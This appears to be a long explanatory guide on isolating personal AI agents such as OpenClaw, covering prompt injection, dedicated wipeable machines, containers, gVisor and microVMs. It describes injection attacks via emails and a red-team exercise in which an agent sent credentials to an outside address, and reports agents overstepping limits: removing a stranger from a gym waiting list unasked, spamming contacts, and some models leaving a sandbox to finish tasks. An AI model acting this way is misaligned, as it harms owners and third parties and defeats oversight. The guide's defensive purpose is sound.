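# Isolated test environments for AI agents: separate hardware, isolated networks and read-only accounts

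## What an isolated test environment is meant to prevent

An isolated test environment for an AI agent is a machine, a section of network and a set of accounts set aside for the agent to keep its errors from affecting other systems. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands on a computer or calling an online service. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may have already deleted a file or sent a message by the time anyone notices its mistake.

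Suppose someone wants an agent on a spare laptop at home to summarise the day's email and propose meeting times. The laptop shares a network with a work computer, a printer, and a file server that holds family photos and tax papers. The agent will probably do this small job well, but the owner worries about what else it could do from its place on the network.

### How an agent works, and how text can hijack it

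Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an ordinary program that takes a fixed set of inputs and might write a file, query a calendar, send an email or run a command. The model only produces text. When that text is a request for a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the output to a list of messages. The model reads the whole list before it chooses the next step.

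A timer might start the agent on the spare laptop at seven in the morning. The software gives the model the owner's standing instructions, any notes from earlier sessions and a description of each tool. The model requests the mail tool, and the software adds thirty new messages to the model's input. The model then requests the calendar, and the software adds the week's appointments. The model writes a summary with two suggested meeting times and stops.

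The weak point is that the list combines the owner's instructions and a stranger's email in the same text, and the model can't reliably tell which to obey. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents and found this mixing in all of them. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in what the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, an email could include an instruction below the signature to forward the last ten invoices to a certain address.

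How often prompt injection works depends on the model and the attacker's persistence. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a page of documentation for a widely used agent, cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have since had successors. The organisers counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so agents presumably carried out harmful actions more often than these rates show. The same page cites published success rates above 80% for attackers who adapt to the defence.

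### OpenClaw and the personal agents of 2026

Where to run an agent used to be a question for software developers, but always-on personal agents have made it a common one. The best known of these agents is OpenClaw, free, open-source software that runs on the user's own machine and does small ongoing tasks across the user's accounts. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built it in November 2025 to organise his own digital life and called it first Clawdbot, then Moltbot, according to AFP's *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media* (2026). By May 2026 more than 360,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, making it the sixth most-starred project there.

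The excitement has since cooled. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that rivals such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork had adopted the idea, and that the remaining users mostly use OpenClaw for chores like watching an inbox. The first example in the project's version 2.0 announcement is an agent that looks through a parent's email for messages from school. The owner of the spare laptop is therefore a fairly typical user.

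OpenClaw's *Security*, the opening page of its security documentation, says that the software "ships with conservative defaults". The defaults it lists concern who can talk to the agent. On an ordinary installation, the control program accepts connections only from its own machine. On most chat channels, the agent ignores messages from unknown senders, who get a pairing code instead.

The defaults for what the agent may do are much looser. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run any command, read and write files, and send messages to anyone on the channels it has. By default, commands run on the machine without an approval prompt, which the developers describe as a deliberate choice for a single trusted owner. The user must also switch on sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to a walled-off part of the system such as a container. The defaults can fairly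 be called "conservative" toward strangers who message the agent directly, but they do little about a stranger who emails the owner, because the agent fetches that message itself.

OpenClaw's developers tell users to assume that attackers can manipulate the model, and to design so that manipulation has a "limited blast radius". Blast radius means the most damage an agent could do with the access it has, whatever goal it is pursuing. In their guidance as of May 2026, the developers also acknowledge that no "perfectly secure" setup exists, and advise users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later.

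Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (February 2026) warns that OpenClaw has limited built-in security controls and should not be run on a standard personal or work computer. It advises anyone who must try the software to use a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer) or a separate physical one, treat that machine as disposable, and give the agent its own accounts and only non-sensitive data. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, also warned that the built-in controls are limited and told users to be ready to add their own. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release, five of them critical. Version 2.0 brought real improvements, including a way to keep passwords and keys out of the chat history, but it left sandboxing off by default.

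### What the owner wants to protect

For the person with the spare laptop, Microsoft's advice comes down to a question about what is within the agent's reach. On an ordinary home network, and with the owner's ordinary logins, a good deal is:

- Other devices. The laptop can open connections to the work computer, the file server and the printer. The work computer is the most awkward of these, since the data on it belongs to an employer who never agreed to the experiment.
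- Files, both those on the laptop and those on any shared folder that the laptop can open. Deletion is one danger and copying is another, and a backup helps only against deletion.
- Accounts. Email matters most, because other services send their password resets there. Logins left on the machine count too. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, notes that the new guided setup starts by scanning the computer for AI sign-ins and keys that the user already has. On the owner's everyday computer the scan might turn up several; on a freshly wiped laptop it can find only what the owner has put there.
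- Money. A browser may hold saved payment cards. The agent also costs money merely by running if its model charges by use, since every turn of the loop is another call to the model. Cost overruns and exposed credentials were among the early troubles of OpenClaw users that *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes.
- People outside the home. Some of them wrote the emails in the mailbox and expect the owner to keep them private. Others have no connection with the owner at all, and the agent can still reach them through the internet.

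The example departs from Microsoft's advice in one respect, because an agent that summarises the owner's mail has to read sensitive data. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer describes a "lethal trifecta" in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. A mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content. The owner can filter what the agent sees, but as long as the agent has to summarise real mail, the ability to communicate is the easiest of the three to remove.

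### Where the harm comes from

*How we contain Claude across products*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in May 2026, sorts the risks of agents by whether they come from the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

A careless user might ask the agent to free disk space and let it run a deletion command they don't understand. A malicious user only needs a way to give it instructions. OpenClaw's developers state that everyone who can message an agent shares the authority its owner gave it, so a house guest who finds the chat window open on the laptop can use the agent's access to the owner's mailbox.

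Harm can also come from an agent that does what nobody asked. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) retells the story of Andrew, an Australian man who had OpenClaw book his gym classes in August 2026. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent removed the person in first place to test whether it could. TechSpot called this unprompted. Andrew's question did partly prompt it, but the agent treated the question as an order. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, noted that he had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not undo it. In a story in The Star, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, said that after he gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts.

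Anthropic has found that its more capable models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Some have left a sandbox to finish a task.

An outside attacker can use prompt injection, as with the email about invoices, or attack the software around the model directly. Attackers can also distribute malicious add-ons. OpenClaw users extend their agents with "skills", packages of instructions that may include programs. According to Pirch and colleagues, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

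Real incidents do not always fit one category. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague an ordinary-looking request to paste instructions into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The colleague did so. Among the routine steps was one that sent login credentials to an outside address, and the agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. An attacker wrote the instructions, but the model received them from a trusting user it had no reason to suspect. Either blocking the agent's connections to unknown addresses or keeping the credentials off the machine would have stopped the theft, whoever was to blame.

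### Approving each action, or restricting what the agent can reach

An owner can limit the damage an agent does by approving or rejecting each action before it happens, or by deciding in advance what the agent can access and letting it work freely within that limit.

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, according to the company's usage data. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

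The approval rate alone does not prove that users stopped paying attention, because most of what a programming agent asks to do is harmless and an attentive user would also approve most of it. Anthropic does not say how many harmful requests users approved. Still, a person who approves thirteen requests for every one they refuse will come to expect that the next one is fine too, and the company reports that the problem appeared within weeks. Its users were also mostly developers, who can read a command and see what it would delete. Approval is a formality from the start for the many people with a spare laptop who lack that skill.

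Approval also fails when the user trusts the request, as the employee in the February exercise did. Having software decide helps only in part. Anthropic built a mode in which a second model screens the agent's actions, and it stops about 83% of the overeager ones. In one prompt injection benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. The rate rose to 5–6% when an attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt each time, which takes very little effort if the attempts are emails.

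Anthropic's main argument for restricting an agent's reach is that risk depends on both how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and screening make failure less likely but don't rule it out, and the possible damage grows with every account and device the owner connects. An agent on a laptop with no route to the file server cannot delete the photos there, even if an email persuades it to try and a tired owner approves.

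Anthropic sells agents and benefits when people feel safe leaving them to run unattended, so its preference is not impartial. But much of the post describes the company's own failures. Willison (2026), in a short comment also titled *How we contain Claude across products*, praised it for that kind of detail because developers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for anyone to judge how far to trust them.

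Restricting an agent's access does not prevent harm inside the area it is allowed to use. The agent on the laptop needs the mailbox, so it can still do harm there. In two of the incidents from which Anthropic says it learned most, data left through a path that was open for legitimate use.

Sandboxing and human approval also complement each other. When Anthropic put Claude Code inside a sandbox, permission requests fell by 84%, and a person who sees few requests has time to read them. The Australian Signals Directorate still advises individuals to review and approve what an agent does, particularly when it involves other people's services. That is reasonable if the requests are rare and written plainly enough for anyone to judge, such as a request to send Anna a message proposing Tuesday at three.

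### Protecting the owner and protecting strangers

Most of a home setup, including a separate laptop, network section and accounts, protects the owner by keeping the agent away from the owner's things. These measures would not have protected the gym-goer who lost a place on the waiting list. Andrew wanted the agent to use the gym's booking system, so any isolation that let it do its job would have let it reach that system. Strangers can also be harmed on a larger scale. In July 2026, Willison wrote about an "accidental cyberattack" by OpenAI on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

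Limiting what the agent can send and change outside the home protects other people. The owner of the spare laptop has already set part of that limit by how they worded the task. An agent asked to propose meeting times needs to read a calendar and show its owner a few lines of text, while one asked to arrange meetings needs permission to write to other people in the owner's name.

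## A dedicated machine that can be wiped

The spare laptop already meets Microsoft's advice to keep an agent off the owner's everyday computer. It is safer mostly because it lacks things that the everyday computer has.

### What a separate computer removes

An agent normally runs with the rights of the person who installed it. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide to deploying OpenClaw, explains that by default the software can open any file that this person's user account can open. On a computer that someone has used for years, that takes in:

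- Browser sessions. After a login, a website gives the browser a small piece of data, a cookie, and treats whoever presents it as the logged-in user. A program that copies the cookie often needs neither the password nor the code from the owner's phone.
- Saved passwords, whether in the browser or in a password manager that the owner has left unlocked.
- SSH and cloud keys. SSH is the usual way to log in to another computer from a command line. People who write software often keep their SSH keys, and the keys to rented servers, as ordinary files in their home folder.
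- Synced folders. If the agent deletes a file from a folder that iCloud Drive or Dropbox keeps in step, the file disappears from the owner's other devices too.
- The clipboard, which holds whatever the owner last copied. Quite often that is a password.
- The kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and devices for every program. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can take over the whole computer, including the files of other users.

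A freshly wiped laptop has none of these except a kernel, which no other computer shares. Someone who takes over the agent through a flaw in its software therefore gets a nearly empty machine. IMDA cites a count of more than 400 recorded vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by late April 2026, over ten of them critical. That count is well above the figure Pirch and colleagues give.

### What a separate computer leaves

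The laptop is still on the home network, so it can try to connect to the file server and the work computer until the owner puts it on its own network segment.

Signing in to personal accounts on the test machine can undo much of the separation. If the owner signs in to the laptop's browser with a personal Google account and turns on syncing, the browser downloads their saved passwords within minutes. Apple devices signed in to the same account can share a clipboard, so a password copied on the owner's phone can be pasted on the test machine.

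Bluetooth connects devices directly by radio, bypassing the router, so network rules don't affect it. Apple's *What to do before you sell, give away, trade in, or recycle* suggests unpairing keyboards and mice from a Mac that is changing hands, because a paired device within range can keep sending input to it. If a keyboard is paired with both machines, the owner could easily type a work password into the wrong one. The simplest solution is to turn Bluetooth off on the laptop, since it has its own keyboard.

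USB devices also bypass the router. If the owner moves a memory stick from the laptop to the work computer, it carries whatever the agent, or someone controlling it, has put there. A reasonable rule is to keep one stick for the laptop and never plug it into another computer. A phone should charge from the wall, since a computer may be able to read its photos over a USB cable.

A separate machine also doesn't change what the agent sends to its model. OpenClaw usually uses a model that runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and IMDA points out that the text of emails and files may go there without the owner knowing.

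### The throwaway test

A test machine should be disposable, but it can be hard to tell whether it still is. A practical test is whether the owner could erase it today and lose nothing that matters. If the owner would first need to copy a few things off it, the machine is no longer disposable.

The test covers losing data but not having it copied, so the owner should also consider whether it would matter if a stranger had read the whole disk and used every account signed in on the machine. It would matter on a laptop that summarises real mail, but the owner can limit the exposure to the mail and calendar. Using a test mailbox could avoid exposing real mail.

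A spare laptop that is still signed in to a personal cloud account doesn't qualify, even though everything on it is also in the cloud, because the agent can change the cloud copy. If the agent deletes photos while tidying a synced folder, they disappear from every synced device, and erasing the laptop won't bring them back. The laptop qualifies once the owner has signed out of the account and erased the laptop.

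A new mini PC can be wiped without losing anything on the day it arrives. Because it is always on, someone then puts the film collection on it. A few months later the family's phones back up to it and it controls the heating. It has become the household's server without anyone deciding that it should, and nobody is willing to erase it any more.

The best defence against this drift is to erase the machine from time to time. Microsoft recommends regular reinstallation because an attacker's foothold may be only a changed setting or an extra line in the agent's instructions, which the owner could easily miss. Scheduling a wipe every couple of months serves both purposes.

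The owner can reasonably keep the agent's notes when wiping the machine, because losing them would mean teaching the agent their preferences again. According to Microsoft, a copy of OpenClaw's workspace folder holds the agent's working state without credentials, while a copy of the folder above it also includes the tokens. Only the workspace copy is suitable for routine use. The owner should read the notes before restoring them, since they may contain instructions planted by an email.

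A rented cloud server works as a dedicated machine if the key to the owner's hosting account is kept elsewhere. The server has no personal files on it, and the owner can delete it from a web page. But if the account key is on the server, the agent could rent more machines at the owner's expense or delete the owner's other servers.

### Wiping the machine, step by step

The owner should wipe the laptop before the agent first runs, to remove personal data and logins, and again at the end, to remove the agent's data and logins. A factory reset does most of this by returning the device to its original software state and removing the user's data and settings, but some steps have to be done before the reset and some after.

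1. Copy off anything worth keeping. At the end of the experiment, take only plain documents and leave programs and settings behind. On a Windows laptop with an encrypted disk, find the BitLocker recovery key as well, because Microsoft warns that a reset from the recovery environment needs it.
2. Sign out of accounts. On newer Macs the erase tool handles this, as Apple's *Erase your Mac* explains. The tool, Erase Assistant, needs macOS 12 or later and either an Apple chip or an Intel chip paired with Apple's T2 security chip. On older Macs the owner signs out of iCloud and iMessage by hand. The Mac then offers to keep a copy of the iCloud data on its disk, so signing out does not by itself empty the machine.
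3. Remove device locks. Activation Lock ties a Mac to its owner's Apple Account so that a thief can't use it. Apple's *Activation Lock for Mac* notes that the lock can stay on even after the owner erases the Mac remotely, which is awkward for the next user. Erase Assistant turns it off, and so does switching off Find My in the iCloud settings.
4. Erase. On a newer Mac, the command is "Erase All Content and Settings", under General and then "Transfer or Reset" in System Settings. In Windows 11, it is "Reset PC", under System and then Recovery. Choose "Remove everything" and turn on "Clean data". The other choice, "Keep my files", preserves the documents and photos that the owner is trying to get rid of.
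5. Reinstall from a source that the agent could not have altered. Windows offers a local reinstall, which reuses files already on the PC, and a cloud download, which fetches a fresh copy. The download is the better choice once an agent has been running commands on the machine. Starting the laptop from a USB installer made on another computer is better still, since the old system then plays no part in its own replacement. Erase Assistant keeps the installed copy of macOS, but older Macs need a full reinstall.
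6. Install all updates before the agent. Free security fixes for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025, so an old laptop should move to Windows 11, or to a current version of Linux if it can't run that.
7. Create new local users, an administrator for the owner and an ordinary user for the agent. IMDA advises against giving OpenClaw administrator rights. If the Windows setup insists on a Microsoft account, make a new one for this machine alone.

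An owner who is getting rid of a Mac doesn't need to set up a new user after the final wipe and can shut it down at the welcome screen. The Eclectic Light Company's *Prepare your Mac for safe disposal* (2025) also recommends using another device to remove the Mac from the Apple Account's list of devices.

### How thoroughly a reset erases data

A reset may leave old files recoverable. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a July 2025 draft for the US standards agency NIST, sort erasure methods by how hard they make recovery:

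- Clearing defeats simple attempts to recover data through the device's normal interface.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, and leaves the storage potentially reusable.
- Destroying makes recovery equally infeasible and the storage useless.

NIST published the final edition that September, replacing guidance from 2014. *What NIST 800-88 Rev. 2 Changes for Device Sanitization*, by Phonecheck, which sells erasure tools, reports that the final text still treats a factory reset as clearing when the device has no way to overwrite its storage. It also recommends purging over clearing whenever possible.

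For the wipe before first use, clearing is about the right standard, because the agent can run a file-recovery program but will not take the disk to a laboratory. A quick reset on a PC may delete only the index that shows where each file is, which would let such a program recover last year's tax return. "Clean data" is therefore worth the extra time even if the owner doesn't plan to sell the laptop. Microsoft says the option makes recovery harder, but that it is meant for consumers and does not meet government or industry standards for erasure.

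Overwriting may leave old data on most recent laptops because they store it in flash memory. A flash drive spreads writes across many cells so that they wear evenly, and it holds spare cells that the operating system cannot address. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity offers the user 900 GB, and old data may survive in the rest. They advise against the old practice of overwriting a drive repeatedly, in as many as 39 passes, because the repetition adds very little protection.

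Cryptographic erasure avoids the problem. The drive or the operating system encrypts everything before storing it, using a key that is only a short string of data. To erase the disk, the computer destroys the key, which can take a fraction of a second however large the disk is. The encrypted data stays where it was, including in the spare cells, but nobody can read it without breaking the encryption. On newer Macs, "Erase All Content and Settings" destroys the keys to the part of the disk that holds the user's data, according to The Eclectic Light Company.

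An old laptop can easily fail to meet the conditions for cryptographic erasure. Every copy of the key must be destroyed. If encryption was turned on after years of use, the spare cells may also still hold unencrypted remnants, which destroying the key does not erase. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore advise against relying on cryptographic erasure if the disk held sensitive data before encryption began and nobody sanitised it first. They are more cautious about encryption done by software than by the drive itself, because the software often stores keys where other programs can reach them on the disk.

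The owner of the spare laptop therefore wipes it, turns on disk encryption, and only then lets the agent open the mail, so that the experiment leaves no unencrypted data to erase in the final wipe. If the old disk held very sensitive unencrypted data, the owner can fit a new drive or look for a sanitise command from the drive's maker, which may erase cells that ordinary overwriting misses.

### What survives a reset

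Firmware is software stored in chips on the circuit board and in parts such as the disk and the Wi-Fi card. Some of it starts the computer before the operating system loads. A factory reset replaces the operating system but generally doesn't change the firmware, so malicious code in the firmware could survive the wipe and infect the new system.

This limit is real, but it probably shouldn't be the main worry for the owner of the spare laptop. Writing to firmware usually takes administrator rights and an attack built for the particular hardware, and a thief can steal invoices from a mailbox without either. The owner can reduce the risk by installing the maker's firmware updates, leaving Secure Boot on (it checks that the startup software carries a trusted signature), and withholding administrator rights from the agent. On Intel Macs, Apple also recommends resetting the NVRAM, a small memory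 for settings, to restore certain security features that someone may have altered. An owner who has good reason to suspect the firmware should stop using the machine.

Resetting the laptop does not delete data that has already left it, such as files synced to a cloud account, messages the agent sent, and email text sent to the model's provider. The owner has to delete this data from each service separately, and may be unable to delete some of it.

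Tokens are the most likely source of trouble after a wipe. A token is a revocable credential that gives a program defined rights to an account, and the mail provider decides whether it is valid. Erasing the laptop destroys only the laptop's copy, so a copy that someone made earlier will keep working until it expires or the owner revokes it. In the attack that Microsoft outlines, the intruder may also use the stolen access to approve new app permissions on the account, which don't depend on the laptop.

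The owner should therefore open each account's security page from another computer, revoke the agent's access, sign out any unfamiliar sessions and remove any app they don't recognise. After a suspected break-in, this is more urgent than wiping the laptop, which can stay disconnected from the network in the meantime.

### Laptop, mini PC, single-board computer or cloud server

Someone without a spare laptop has to buy or rent a machine, and a shortage of memory chips has raised the price of the small computers usually recommended as a cheap option. The Raspberry Pi is the best-known single-board computer, a complete computer on one small circuit board. The model with 16 GB of memory cost $120 at its launch in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *16GB Raspberry Pi 5 hiked to $385*. Upton (2026), in *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products*, announced the increase to $385 in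 November and described the shortage as temporary. James (2026), in *Why the Raspberry Pi 5 now costs three times its launch price*, found the price unchanged on 5 December and thought the increases might not reverse soon.

An agent that uses a model on someone else's servers doesn't need much memory, because the heavy computation happens elsewhere. In October, Upton (2026) announced in *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5* that the 2 GB versions cost $67.50 for the Pi 4 and $77.50 for the Pi 5. These boards may struggle if the agent has to operate a web browser. The 8 GB Pi 5 costs about $200 as a bare board, and Williams (2026), in *After Raspberry Pi price hikes, this $260 kit is now the smarter buy*, recommends a $260 kit that includes the accessories. Among mini PCs, a Mac mini with 16 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage costs $899, according to Tom's Hardware's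 *Apple price hikes continue*.

| Option | Cost | Separation from the home | Wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare laptop | Nothing, if already owned | Own hardware, but on the home network; has a camera and microphone | Factory reset; old unencrypted data may need extra care |
| Mini PC | $899 for a Mac mini | Own hardware, but on the home network | Factory reset; tends to acquire other household jobs |
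| Raspberry Pi | $67.50 to $385, plus accessories | Own hardware, but on the home network | Rewrite or replace the memory card |
| Cloud server | Rent for as long as it exists | No direct route to devices at home; often reachable from the whole internet | Delete it and create another |

The Raspberry Pi is the easiest of the physical machines to wipe well. It normally starts from a removable memory card, so the owner can rewrite the card on another computer without relying on the old system to erase itself. The card is flash memory and may keep remnants of old data, but a new one is cheap. Removing the card doesn't remove the startup firmware, which is stored on a small chip on the board.

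A cloud server is easy to replace, but the customer has to trust the hosting company to erase the old one. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that customers have no direct access to the physical disks, so cryptographic erasure may be their only option, and they suggest finding out what the company offers before storing anything sensitive. Some services rent a complete Windows desktop, which the customer can reset in a few clicks. Microsoft warns that the reset also deletes any saved restore points and cannot be undone.

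The cloud server's other weakness is its exposure to the internet. A home router normally blocks connections from outside, but a rented server often has a public address as soon as it starts. SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs on cloud machines, cites researchers who found more than 21,000 OpenClaw control programs open to the internet. The figure does not show how many were on rented servers, but a public address makes it easier to expose one by mistake.

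The spare laptop is the obvious choice for the owner in the example. It costs nothing, and tape can cover the camera, though the microphone has to be switched off in the settings. If the owner had no spare laptop, the 8 GB Raspberry Pi kit would probably do the same job for less than a third of the price of the Mac mini. A cloud server suits someone who can't change the router, for instance in a shared flat, and is willing to keep a credential for their mailbox on a machine that strangers can try to reach.

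## Containers and virtual machines on the test machine

A spare laptop keeps the agent away from the owner's everyday computer, but a further boundary inside the laptop can still be useful. Within a day or two, the laptop holds the login for the mailbox, the key to a paid model service, a log of what the agent did, and perhaps firewall rules that limit where the agent can connect. An agent that runs directly on the laptop with enough rights could copy or change any of these. It might loosen a firewall rule that got in the way of a task, and someone who had hijacked the agent would have good reason to delete the log.

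A container or virtual machine (VM) puts the agent in a smaller space and leaves those things outside, on the host. The host is the machine and operating system that run the containers or VMs, in this case the laptop.

Running the agent in a container or VM on the laptop also makes resets quick. Wiping and reinstalling the laptop can take an evening, while deleting a container or returning a VM to a saved state takes about a minute, so the owner can do it on a mild suspicion that something is wrong. Stapelberg (2026), in *Coding Agent VMs on NixOS with microvm.nix*, wanted to run programming agents in a VM that had no personal files and that he could throw away if malware got in.

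Most people who use programming agents seem to run them without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people and found that fewer than 40% of the 68 who used programming agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents from his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech, and he treats the result as an informal signal. The share is probably lower among people with less technical knowledge.

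The boundary protects a credential only if the credential stays outside it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends running a proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests, outside the boundary. The agent sends requests without a key, and the proxy adds the key before forwarding them. Someone who takes over the agent can then use the service while the takeover lasts but can't steal the key.

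### How a Linux container works

A container is a group of ordinary processes, or running programs, with a restricted view of the system. It does not simulate hardware. The Linux kernel restricts this view using several features that existed before containers became popular.

Namespaces give a group of processes its own version of something the whole computer normally shares. If a container has its own process namespace, a program inside it that lists the running processes finds only those in the container. Other namespaces do the same for the file tree and network connections. Docker, whose software made containers popular, notes that the namespace code has been in wide use since 2008, so people have had a long time to find its faults.

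Control groups measure and limit how much memory, processor time and disk activity a container uses. They keep a runaway agent from freezing the laptop, but they don't hide anything on the laptop from the agent.

Capabilities divide the powers of root, the Linux administrator account, into separate rights, such as the right to change network settings. Docker starts containers with a short list of these rights, so root inside a container can do less than root on the host. The two are still the same account unless Docker is set to map the container's root to an unprivileged user on the host, which is off by default.

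System-call filters restrict what a program can request from the kernel. A program makes a system call whenever it opens a file, starts another program or sends data. The usual filtering mechanism is seccomp, and Docker's default filter blocks about 44 calls, according to Anthropic.

In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) consider seccomp, which filters system calls, to be a container's most important security boundary. They also note that a stricter filter protects more of the kernel but breaks software that needs the blocked calls. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224. This tradeoff is worse for agents because they install and run programs that nobody chose in advance, so the filter has to be fairly loose.

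Behind the filter, every container shares the host's kernel. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, points out that a single flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. Amazon's early design for Lambda, its service for running customers' code, reflected this concern. Agache and colleagues recall that Amazon used containers to separate one customer's programs from each other but always put different customers in different VMs.

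On a Mac, Docker and Podman, a similar program, run their containers inside a Linux VM, as Prasakis notes. The containers therefore share the VM's kernel rather than the Mac's. A program that breaks out of a container lands in the VM, though it may still be able to reach any folders that the VM shares with the Mac.

### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source program from Google, keeps the convenience of containers but puts a substitute kernel between the agent and the real one. The substitute is called the Sentry, and it runs in user space, the part of the system where ordinary programs run.

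When a program in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry handles it. If a program requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without using the host's kernel. Some work needs the host, such as reading a file from a shared folder. The Sentry can make only a limited set of system calls for this, and the Gofer, a helper process with slightly more rights, handles what the Sentry can't. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, no system call from the container passes straight through to the host's kernel. But a program can't use any kernel feature that gVisor's developers haven't rebuilt.

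gVisor's developers state that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. They also wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents the memory errors behind many kernel flaws. The developers are describing their own product, but Anthropic, which runs code for its claude.ai chat service in gVisor, reports that gVisor has been dependable and that flaws appeared in components Anthropic built itself.

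Like any boundary, gVisor doesn't stop the agent from misusing a mailbox that the agent is allowed to open. It also doesn't stop side-channel attacks, in which a program infers secrets from how the processor behaves.

The slowdown depends on the job. Anthropic reports that pure calculation runs at full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that opens and closes many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents (2026)*, which describes agents in a healthcare setting, puts the overhead at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection and 20 to 40% for reading files from start to finish. Those agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each response from the model, so the overhead would go unnoticed. A mail agent also spends most of its time waiting for the model, but a programming agent that installs thousands of small files would slow down more.

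Some of the less favorable gVisor benchmarks are out of date. Most of the tests in gVisor's *Performance Guide* used ptrace, the slowest way of intercepting system calls. The guide recommends a newer method, Systrap, which is now the default. Compatibility has also improved. gVisor (2026) reports that the software around agents now runs well in its sandbox, based on a demonstration with three agents talking to each other.

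On a Linux laptop, the owner installs gVisor's `runsc` program, registers it with Docker and adds `--runtime=runsc` to the command that starts the container. Running `dmesg` inside the container shows whether it is using gVisor. If it is, the command prints made-up messages such as "Committing treasure map to memory" instead of the host's kernel log.

### Full virtual machines and microVMs

A VM has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs the VM, using features built into the processor. The system inside the VM is called the guest. If the agent exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel, it controls the guest, but it would need another flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device to reach the laptop.

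VMs also use less of the host's kernel than containers do, and use it in more ordinary ways. Agache and colleagues cite research that found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, which in their experience is mostly the code that a hypervisor relies on.

A hypervisor can itself be a large program, though. QEMU, a common choice on Linux, has more than 1.4 million lines of code because it can simulate many devices. Anthropic therefore warns that a VM is not automatically safer than gVisor. The owner can reduce this risk by removing simulated devices that a mail agent doesn't need, such as the sound card and USB ports, and by turning off the clipboard shared with the host.

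MicroVMs go further and leave out most devices from the start. Amazon's Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU. It gives the guest a disk, a network connection and a simple text console, but no USB or graphics card, and it can't start Windows. Amazon built it to run thousands of small programs from multiple customers on the same server.

A home user is more likely to encounter a microVM as an option in container software. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* shows how to run an agent through Podman, with a setting that starts the container in a microVM with 4 GB of memory and four processors. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes Docker Sandboxes, which gives each programming agent its own microVM.

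The security company Trail of Bits warned that, since August 2026, it has not been safe to assume that an ordinary VM will contain a model skilled at cyberattack. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes this warning with approval.

### Start-up time and overhead

Published start-up times vary widely, mostly because the tests measure different things. Agache and colleagues at Amazon found that Firecracker took less than 125 milliseconds to boot a stripped-down Linux kernel to its first program. *Goldilocks Isolation (2025)* timed the complete start of a container and got 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor and 2.4 for Firecracker. The paper presents a competing system, Edera, but it explains why its Firecracker figure is so much higher than Amazon's.

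Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give rough startup times of 300 milliseconds for Docker without root rights, 200 for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker. Of these, they ran only Docker themselves, along with their own tool, Sandlock. Sandlock confines a program with the host kernel's features and starts in about 6 milliseconds, which matters when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute. They still recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers on one machine.

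| Boundary | What lies between the agent and the host's kernel | Start-up | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | A system-call filter | 0.3 to 0.6 seconds | Low |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel in user space, with a filter behind it | 0.2 to 0.7 seconds | None for calculation; high for work with many small files |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | A guest kernel and a small hypervisor | About 0.1 seconds for the kernel alone, 2.4 for a complete container | About 3 MB of memory |
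| Full VM (QEMU) | A guest kernel and a large hypervisor | Usually several seconds | About 131 MB of memory |

The memory figures, from Agache and colleagues, exclude the memory the guest uses, which is far larger. Allocating half the memory of an old 8 GB laptop to a VM could make the laptop feel slow.

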